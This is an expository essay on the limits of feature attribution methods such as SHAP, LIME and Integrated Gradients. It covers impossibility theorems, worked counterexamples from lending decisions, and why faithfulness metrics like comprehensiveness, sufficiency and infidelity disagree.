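Models that share an attribution can differ in ways that matter to users. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, whatever a user wants to know about a feature's effect near an input, some models have the same attribution but differ in exactly that respect.

Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output, as Shapley values do. When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method, in their sense, gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

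Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Say the user wants to know whether a small raise would increase an applicant's score (the null hypothesis) or reduce it (the alternative). The user sees the attribution and applies some rule for choosing between the two, which may include a coin toss. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the null hypothesis, taken at the worst model for which it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it, taken at the worst model for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that

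specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for both, which reaches this limit. So no way of reading the attribution has a better worst case than guessing.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Two models score applicants by income (in thousands), and each model's scores follow straight lines between the points in the table.

| Income | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
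|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Score from model 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The applicant earns 50. Half of the reference applicants earn 20 and half earn 80, so the average reference score is 0.30 under both models. With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 under both models. But a small raise would increase the applicant's score under model 1 and lower it under model 2. By changing the scores at 20 and 80, we could make the shared attribution zero or negative without changing any score between 45 and 55. By linearity, the same argument applies to models with many features, because we can let the others contribute nothing. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature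 would have no effect.

The theorem assumes that the feature takes more than a few values, so the two lending rules illustrate the problem but are not strictly an instance of it. The theorem also assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this last condition. Decision trees produce steps rather than slopes, but the income example still works for them because it only requires that scores far from the applicant can vary independently of scores nearby.

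### Is the worst case typical?

A worst case over all possible networks includes some that no one would ever train. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. One is a calculation for curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, which are too simple for the main theorem to cover. They draw the coefficient a from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of reference data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time.

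The other answer comes from experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks and explained their outputs for 20 test cases. To measure each feature's actual effect, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature raised the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

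SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

The results on direction are less damning than they look. To predict direction, the researchers checked whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, much as a user might read a positive bar as "more of this helps". But in a linear model, a feature's SHAP share is its coefficient multiplied by the distance of its value from the mean. A feature can therefore get a negative share for anyone whose value is below the mean, even if increasing it always raises the score. If values are spread evenly around the mean, the sign of the share predicts direction no better than chance. Dividing the share by the distance from the mean would recover the coefficient exactly.

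So these results show that a common way of reading attributions fails, but they are weaker evidence that the attributions contain no usable information. The same effect could explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no one has a value below the minimum. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of reading the attribution, or to the sensitivity results, for which the researchers used only the attribution's size and ignored its sign.

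### What the theorems leave standing

A user who knows that a model is linear can use attributions to calculate the effect of any change, provided that the applicant's value for each changed feature differs from the reference value. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still mislead because they depend on the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant's.

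Restricting the class of models can also help. A lender could require during training that the score never fall as income rises, which would settle the direction of the effect before anyone computed an attribution. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still applies if the only restriction is a limit on how steep the model can be.

For any model, with independent sampling, a feature that the model never reads gets a share of exactly zero. A nonzero share therefore proves that the model reads the feature, once sampling error is ruled out. A share of zero doesn't prove that the model never reads it. That the model reads the feature is the weakest of the five things that "missed payment was a reason" can mean.

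For anything stronger, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They work out the cost for a user who wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. The user tries n random values in that range. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

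1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a movement of 5% and an effect of 1%, five queries detect the effect about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%. That is practical for a credit model on the lender's own computer, but brute force soon becomes impractical as more features are added. For a single yes-or-no feature such as our applicant's missed payment, one extra query is enough.

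### A score of zero for the feature that decides

Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators have made a different argument against SHAP, using models small enough to check by hand. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three features. Features 1 and 2 can each be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are twelve possible inputs. When feature 1 is 1, the model always outputs 1. When feature 1 is 0, the model outputs 0 for four of the six inputs, 4 for one and 7 for the other.

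The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), for which the output is 1. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the values of the other two features. If all twelve inputs are equally likely in the reference data, the expected outputs are as follows.

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| 2 only | 5/3 |
| 3 only | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, with or without the others | 1 |

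Learning feature 1 sometimes lowers the expected output (from 17/12 or 5/3 to 1) and sometimes raises it (from 1/2 to 1). With the Shapley weights, these changes cancel exactly:

−5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0.

Feature 1 therefore gets a SHAP score of 0, feature 2 gets 0.083 and feature 3 gets −0.5. Anyone who read the scores as measures of importance would rank feature 1 last, even though it is the only feature that matters.

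A defender of SHAP can reply that these scores are correct answers to a different question. They add up to −5/12, the output of 1 minus the average output of 17/12, as completeness requires. Feature 3 gets a large negative score because knowing that it equals 2 rules out the outputs of 4 and 7. SHAP was designed to divide the difference between an output and an expected output among the features, not to test whether a feature is sufficient. Létoffé and colleagues themselves blame the choice of expected output as the quantity to divide, not Shapley's formula, and propose dividing a different quantity.

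A more specific objection to the example is that Létoffé and colleagues present the model as a classifier, so its outputs are names of classes, and an average of class names means little. If we instead explain whether the model outputs class 1, SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 1/2 and the other two features 0, which is what the critics want. Feature 1's score of exactly zero in the original example also depends on the numbers used to name the classes. If the classes called 7 and 4 were called 2 and 3, feature 1 would get 11/36 and rank first.

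However, explaining the decision doesn't always help. Suppose a lender denies anyone who has a missed payment or lacks a guarantor, and an applicant has both a missed payment and a guarantor. The missed payment is enough for a denial, so the guarantor makes no difference. With 50/50 reference data, the guarantor still gets an attribution of −1/8, because having one makes a denial less likely on average. This accurately describes average risk, but it could lead the applicant to think the guarantor affected this decision.

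The objection about class names also does not apply to another example in the same paper, because its outputs are ordinary quantities. The input to be explained has two yes-or-no features, both present. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is present. If feature 1 is absent, the output is 3/2 with feature 2 and −1/2 without it. Feature 1 again gets a SHAP score of 0, although removing it would change the output from 1 to 3/2. Feature 2 gets 0.25, although removing it would not change the output.

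People rely on the inference that this example refutes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues treated criteria with Shapley values close to zero as having no effect on the survival results. The impossibility theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The two-feature example does cover it, and shows that a criterion with a Shapley value of zero could still have an effect. The researchers would need to recompute the result without that criterion to find out whether it does.

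Explanations based on sufficient reasons avoid this fault. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) computes such explanations for networks that recognise handwritten digits. According to the paper, its method, unlike SHAP, is guaranteed to leave out completely irrelevant features.

### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

The results so far concern particular ways of summarising a model, while *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a theorem about all simplifications. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the model f, a definition that fits a surrogate model better than a bar chart of attributions. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The complexity-gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed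 constant, g and f disagree on at least one input.

The proof is brief. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be less complex than we assumed. This formalizes Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model.

However, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the function a model computes, not on the model's size. A network with a billion weights that had learned exactly Rule A would have a short explanation with no errors. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so a lender usually can't tell how much its model could be simplified without loss.

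The theorem also leaves open how many inputs the explanation gets wrong and whether anyone will encounter them. The essay *The Explainability Trilemma* (2026), from the newsletter Burden of Proof, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation might match the model on every scan that a clinic could produce and fail only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. Similarly, Rao shows that for models whose output changes gradually, the complexity needed for a given average error depends on the dimension of the region where the data lie, not on the number of features. If data with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the complexity grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

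Rao also derives a trilemma for regulators. He says they cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error. The result relies on a bound on error at the worst input, so it doesn't rule out a simple explanation that is right for 999 applicants in 1,000, which may be all a regulator needs.

Agreement on the inputs that occur in use may not last if those inputs change. Suppose that everyone with a missed payment at our lender also has high debt. The rule "deny anyone with a missed payment" then matches Rule A on every file the lender has seen. It stops matching when the lender starts to attract people who have missed a payment but owe little. The Burden of Proof essay therefore asks that an assurance case state which inputs count as normal use, and that someone monitor whether they change.

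Counterfactual claims have this problem even if the applicants never change. Our applicant might ask what would happen if she paid off her debt but the missed payment stayed on file. The simple rule predicts another denial, while Rule A would approve her. The lender has never seen this kind of file, so the two rules' perfect agreement on past files is no evidence about the answer.

### Explanations as idealisations

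Some critics conclude that a surrogate can offer only a rationalisation, because it computes a different function from the model and sometimes disagrees with it. Defenders drawing on the philosophy of science accept both facts but argue that they matter less than the critics think, since scientists routinely learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not attract one another, and a more accurate equation exists, but people who learn the law still come to understand something about how gases behave. Biologists use a model of an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-run benefit of returning favours.

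On this view, LIME's linear formula is a deliberate simplification of the same kind. It is short enough to follow, gives zero weight to features that made little difference, and leaves out patterns the user didn't ask about. Oh and Jin report that philosophers disagree about what idealisations are but agree that their value doesn't come from accuracy.

The defence refutes the claim that an imperfect surrogate can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. Physicists trust the ideal gas law because they have tested it and know when it fails. Trusting a LIME surrogate in the same way would require measuring its fit near the applicant and knowing something about where that fit fails.

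The simplification can also leave out information that the reader needs. For Rule A, LIME gives each flag its own coefficient, which doesn't show that the flags matter only together and that clearing either one would therefore be enough to get the loan. The applicant needs to know this, even if a developer who only wants to know which features the model uses near this applicant does not.

### From the model to the world

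Many people use attributions to learn about the data rather than the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to produce explanations. In 42% of those 150 papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data and not just the model, such as which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. One paper recommended a machine-learning model combined with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

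Ragodos and colleagues tested such inferences on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true marginal effect, meaning how much the outcome changes with the feature. They made the true relationship linear to give SHAP and LIME an easy task. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, often getting even the sign wrong, and the match got worse as the number of features increased. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

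For SHAP, much of the problem is again that each share depends on the distance from the mean. Suppose each extra thousand of income lowers the risk of default by one percentage point and the mean income is 50 thousand. Someone who earns 40 thousand gets a SHAP share of +10 points for income, and someone who earns 60 thousand gets −10. A researcher who concluded from the first person's chart that income has a positive effect on default would get the direction of the effect wrong. Ragodos and colleagues recommend dividing each share by the distance from the mean, which corrects this error. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME did not help. They conclude that explanations should be used to propose hypotheses about data and not to confirm them.

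A more accurate model or a more faithful explanation still won't show what causes an outcome in the world because, as Oh and Jin argue, neither accuracy nor faithfulness tests for causes. The same is true of a detailed account of a network's internal circuits, which gives more information than an attribution does, but only about the network.

An opponent could object that a reliable instrument gives us knowledge whether or not we understand how it works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. When an accurate model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, a lender can reasonably believe it but can't infer the mechanism.

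Oh and Jin therefore distinguish claims about how something actually works from claims about how it possibly works. Even a claim about how it possibly works requires outside knowledge. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" was accurate, and LIME seems to have explained it correctly. Everyone knew enough about atheism and email headers not to take the word as a clue to what makes people atheists. Researchers who study a less familiar subject may not know enough to rule out a similar mistake.

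A lender can often avoid the problem by claiming less. The statement that our applicant would have been approved without the missed payment is a claim about the model, and the lender can check it with one query. The lender needs evidence about borrowers if it adds that paying on time would make her less likely to default.

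## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

A lender can check one claim about one applicant with a single query. Choosing between LIME and SHAP for thousands of applicants is harder, because the lender needs to know which method gives more faithful explanations overall. Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of faithfulness. Most involve altering the input based on the explanation and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies. The measures often rank the same explanations differently, largely because they test different claims about the model.

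### The main measures

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output we want to explain, such as the probability of denial. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests whether an attribution predicts changes in this score. The analyst draws a random perturbation I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual drop in the score with the drop that the attributions φ predict:

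infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ].

The term φ·I is each feature's attribution multiplied by the amount the feature changed, summed over all features. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of 0.

Some explanations only name features, without giving numbers. For these, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models, introduced two measures. If R is the set of named features, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

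sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

For a faithful explanation, comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the features the explanation names should lower the model's score. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how far the score falls when only those features are kept.

Deletion and insertion curves, from *RISE* (2018), test a whole ranking of features, usually the pixels of an image. For the deletion curve, the analyst removes pixels, most important first, and plots the model's score. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. For the insertion curve, the analyst starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

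Suppose a lender tells our applicant, who has both flags, that it denied the application because of "high debt". Removing a flag means setting it to absent.

| | Rule A (denies if both) | Rule B (denies if either) |
|---|---|---|
| Denial score with both flags | 1 | 1 |
| Denial score without high debt | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 1 | 0 |
| Denial score with only high debt | 0 | 1 |
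| Sufficiency (low is good) | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule A the explanation has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency, and under Rule B the reverse. All four results are correct, because comprehensiveness tests whether removing the debt would have changed the decision, while sufficiency tests whether the debt was enough by itself to produce the decision.

An explanation that named both flags would get perfect scores on both measures under both rules. Longer explanations therefore have an advantage, so only explanations of the same length can be compared fairly. The scores also depend on the model. Under Rule B, an explanation that names only one flag can't score above 0 on comprehensiveness, so a poor score doesn't show that a better explanation of that length exists.

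This makes it risky to compare scores between models. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) retrained a classifier with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Its accuracy and fairness did not change, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. They conclude that the explanations became less faithful. The retrained classifier may instead rely on more words at once, as Rule A relies on two flags, so that no short list of them is enough.

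Infidelity can rank the same two explanations of the same model differently, depending on which perturbations the analyst chooses. Under Rule A, the Shapley explanation attributes 1/2 to each flag, and an alternative explanation attributes 1 to each. If the perturbations remove one flag at a time, the Shapley explanation has an infidelity of 1/4 and the alternative has 0, so the alternative scores better. If they remove debt alone, the missed payment alone or both, equally often, the Shapley explanation scores better, with an infidelity of 1/6 against 1/3.

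### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features can create an input unlike any the model learned from. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the score may then change because the input is strange, not because the features mattered. The score can also stay the same even when the removed features mattered. Some classifiers have a catch-all class for anything they don't recognise, and an input from that class usually stays in it whatever the analyst removes.

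The best-known fix is ROAR (remove and retrain), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The analyst removes the features that a method ranks highest from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with missing features, such inputs are no longer unlike its training data. ROAR takes a lot of computation because it repeats the training five times for each combination of explanation method and amount of removal.

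But ROAR tests retrained models, not the model that made the decision. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the earlier example, the model reads flag 1 and ignores flag 2, and the two are always equal in the data. An explanation that names flag 1 is right. But when ROAR removes flag 1, the new model learns to use flag 2 and accuracy doesn't fall. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed.

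ROAR also favours blurry explanations of images. In the *Fine-Grained* experiments, smoothing alone brought one method's importance maps level with the leading methods on ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds the same bias in ROAR and in ROAD, a later variant that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours and skips the retraining. The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information and a blurry map marks them for removal together, which improves the score without making the map a more accurate account of which pixels the model used.

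Another way to avoid strange inputs is to compare only real ones. One of the measures in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) checks whether inputs that share an explanation also share an output. This works for rules such as anchors, which apply to many applicants at once, but not for SHAP charts, because hardly any two applicants get exactly the same numbers. The paper concludes that faithfulness can be impossible to verify when there are too many different explanations.

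### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test a method on a model for which they already know something about the right explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and explaining the network again. The randomised network has lost what it learned, so its explanations should change. Some popular image methods produced much the same picture as before, so they do not explain what the network had learned.

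Passing this test proves little, because any procedure whose results depend on the weights will pass, even if it misrepresents them. For example, SHAP would probably give a different chart if we replaced Rule A with random outputs, yet it gives identical charts for Rule A and Rule B when the reference applicant has neither flag.

In a planted-feature test, researchers alter the training data so that the model must rely on a particular feature to be accurate. An explanation method fails if it doesn't highlight that feature. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object that the test gives only indirect evidence of importance. The gain in accuracy shows that the model uses the feature, but not how much the feature contributes to one output. A method that finds a strong planted feature might still miss a weak one, or a pair of features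 that matter only together.

Additive models allow a more exact test because they are sums of separate terms, such as F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂, x₃), and the value of each term is its true contribution to the output. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) use these models to test explanations. Where a term combines several features, they add the explanation's numbers for those features and compare the total with the term's value.

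On 2,000 synthetic models, every method's errors grew with the number of features and the number and complexity of interactions. On real data, error was measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when an explanation gives all the contributions in the right proportions. For an additive model of FICO credit data, SHAP had an error of 0.003 and LIME 0.949. For an additive neural network on the same data, SHAP had an error of 0.001 and LIME 0.193.

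SHAP's advantage here is partly by definition. Exact Shapley values with independent sampling would match these totals perfectly, because they are linear and add up to the output minus the average, which the test adds back. SHAP's errors must therefore come from estimation. LIME measures slopes near the input, which may differ from a term's total contribution.

The totals also don't show how a method divides credit within a term. Rule A is one term that uses both flags, so an attribution that gave all the credit to debt would pass, just as an even split would. The 2021 version of the framework reports an extra score for how closely the explanation's features match the model's terms. For Rule A that score is only 1/2, which indicates that the comparison is coarse.

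### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can test a faithfulness measure by checking whether it gives a high score to an explanation they know is right. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. They treated the pixels on the tree's path to its output as the true explanation, weighting them by impurity, a training statistic that reflects how well each split separates the data. They then scored these explanations with four measures, expecting perfect results.

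| Measure | Perfect score, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Faithfulness correlation compares attributions with the changes in output when the analyst replaces groups of features, and faithfulness estimate does this one feature at a time. Region perturbation averages the drop in output as the analyst disturbs more of the top-ranked regions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the worse results on images with textured backgrounds to unfamiliar inputs, because removed pixels turn black, which looks more unnatural against texture. They conclude that the measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

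The study doesn't quite establish this, because its "perfect" explanations may not deserve perfect scores. Siala and colleagues pointed out that a path can include conditions that make no difference to the output. Infidelity tests predictions of how the output will change, and impurity weights aren't such predictions. Under region perturbation, the average drop in output may not reach 1 even for the best ranking. The enormous range of infidelity scores is still a practical problem, since an average of 86 million is useless for comparing methods.

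Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a cleaner test at the bank Capital One. They used the true feature contributions in a logistic regression on a synthetic dataset as explanations, then shuffled a growing share of them between rows. A sound measure's score should get steadily worse as more rows receive another row's explanation. This happened with a measure based on removing features in order of importance, but not with PGI (prediction gap on important features), which adds noise to the top-ranked features and records how far the output moves.

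*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines diagnosticity as the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Estimating it requires pairs in which researchers already know which explanation is more faithful, so the study uses random explanations as the less faithful ones. High diagnosticity therefore shows that a measure can distinguish a serious explanation from noise, which is much easier than choosing between LIME and SHAP.

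### How often do methods and measures disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numbers different methods gave to features were not comparable.

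Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has twenty features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, but Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

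The pattern on the tabular data suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed strongly with smoothed gradients, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Plain and smoothed gradients estimate how fast the output changes with a feature, while the other two estimate how much the feature's value contributed to the output. The output can change quickly with a feature that contributed little, so both kinds of method could be right.

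Practitioners rarely resolve disagreements this way. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Looking for methods that agree does not solve the problem, because a shared weakness can make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) even trains models so that explanation methods will agree about them. One measure that Barr and colleagues tested gives the highest scores to the explanations most similar to all the others. They warn that if most of the candidates are poor, the top-scoring one will probably be poor too.

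Faithfulness measures also disagree with one another, so they don't settle which explanation is best. Barr and colleagues compared three measures on one synthetic and four public tabular datasets and found little consensus about which explanations were best. On one dataset, they used PGI to compare versions of Integrated Gradients with different reference data. As they added noise to more features, the top-ranked version changed twice. With one type of noise, PGI also ranked random explanations above one of the real ones.

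More recent work has not removed the problem. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 studies, identifies twenty criteria for a good explanation, and warns that results may reflect the evaluation's settings instead of the explanation's quality. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still uses the faithfulness estimate, despite its poor record in earlier tests. For explanations written by language models, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness tests disagreed on 48% of cases in one dataset, averaged over four models.

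Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is better than choosing one measure after seeing the results, but combining the measures into a single score would be a mistake. For the explanation "high debt", comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is 0 under both rules, so the combined score loses the information that distinguishes the rules.

### Faithfulness as three choices

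Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer the most developed account of why measures disagree. They write a faithfulness measure as

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν,

where e is the explanation. The distribution ν gives the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs to set beside the original. The assessment ℓ states what counts as a favourable response from the model in each comparison. The aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

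| Measure | Comparison | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Subtract a random perturbation | Score changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace a random set of features | Larger drops go with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturb growing sets of top features | Score falls | Mean |
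| PGI | Add noise to top features | Score moves in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Restore growing sets of top features | Score is high | Mean |
| PGU | Add noise to the other features | Score stays the same | Mean |

PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, is the counterpart of PGI. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call the area over the perturbation curve "region perturbation".

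Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse another's ranking of attributions. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing a feature never raises the score, and removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

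| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but ranks last on the other two measures. Features 1 and 2 do little without the others, so keeping only those two leaves a score of 1.

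Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement about faithfulness. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea that is too general to apply without more detail, or they may agree on exactly what to measure and differ only in how accurately they measure it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second description fits best. An explanation is faithful if what it says about the model is true, but a list of features can be read in more than one way. "High debt" could mean that the denial depended on debt or that debt was enough for it, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning applies.

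### A bank's credit-denial notices

Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the principal reasons a lender must give when it denies credit. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of one approved reference profile among the factors. The denial notice names the k factors with the largest shares.

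Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a particular measure of faithfulness. Let N be the factors that the notice names and D a random group of factors that we replace with the reference values. The measure is the correlation, over random choices of D, between

s(x) − s(x with D replaced) and |N ∩ D| / k.

The second quantity is the share of the named factors that are in D. A notice therefore does well if replacing more of its factors tends to lower the applicant's risk score further. When the groups D are drawn with KernelSHAP's weights, ranking notices of the same length by this correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the average Shapley value of their factors. By using this procedure, the bank adopts a definition of faithfulness that may or may not suit a denial notice.

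The bank's researchers illustrate their method with a reference profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant was denied instead of approved and help her see where she fell short. An applicant might differ most from an excellent borrower in the length of her credit history, but from a barely acceptable one in her missed payments. The bank's procedure allows either profile.

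How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Drop if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
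| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help her more than any other correction. Suppose her log-odds are 6 above the approval threshold. Correcting both named factors would lower them by 5.5, so she would still be denied, whereas correcting utilisation and delinquency would lower them by 7 and she would be approved.

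Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, calculated on the log-odds, would lead to different notices here. A notice ranks highest on comprehensiveness if it lists delinquency and either utilisation or credit history, because correcting those two factors lowers the score most. It ranks highest on sufficiency if it lists delinquency and inquiries, the pair that also ranks highest by Shapley value, because those two alone keep the score highest.

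Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not work in every case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking assigns no effect to either. This happens under Rule B, where the ranking would leave the lender with no reason to give our applicant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports using a reference profile near the threshold but does not determine how to divide joint effects.

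### Does the use fix the measure?

Other researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the disagreements. Azzolin and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, question whether faithfulness is even "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks. If the concept is unsound, specifying the use more carefully won't fix the problem.

The two lending rules count against this view. Once the lender specifies what it is claiming when it cites "high debt", either comprehensiveness or sufficiency gives the right answer, and the apparent conflict disappears. The disagreements do discredit the unqualified statement that an explanation, or a method, is faithful. A lender that reports a "faithfulness score of 0.9" without naming the claim gives an auditor very little information.

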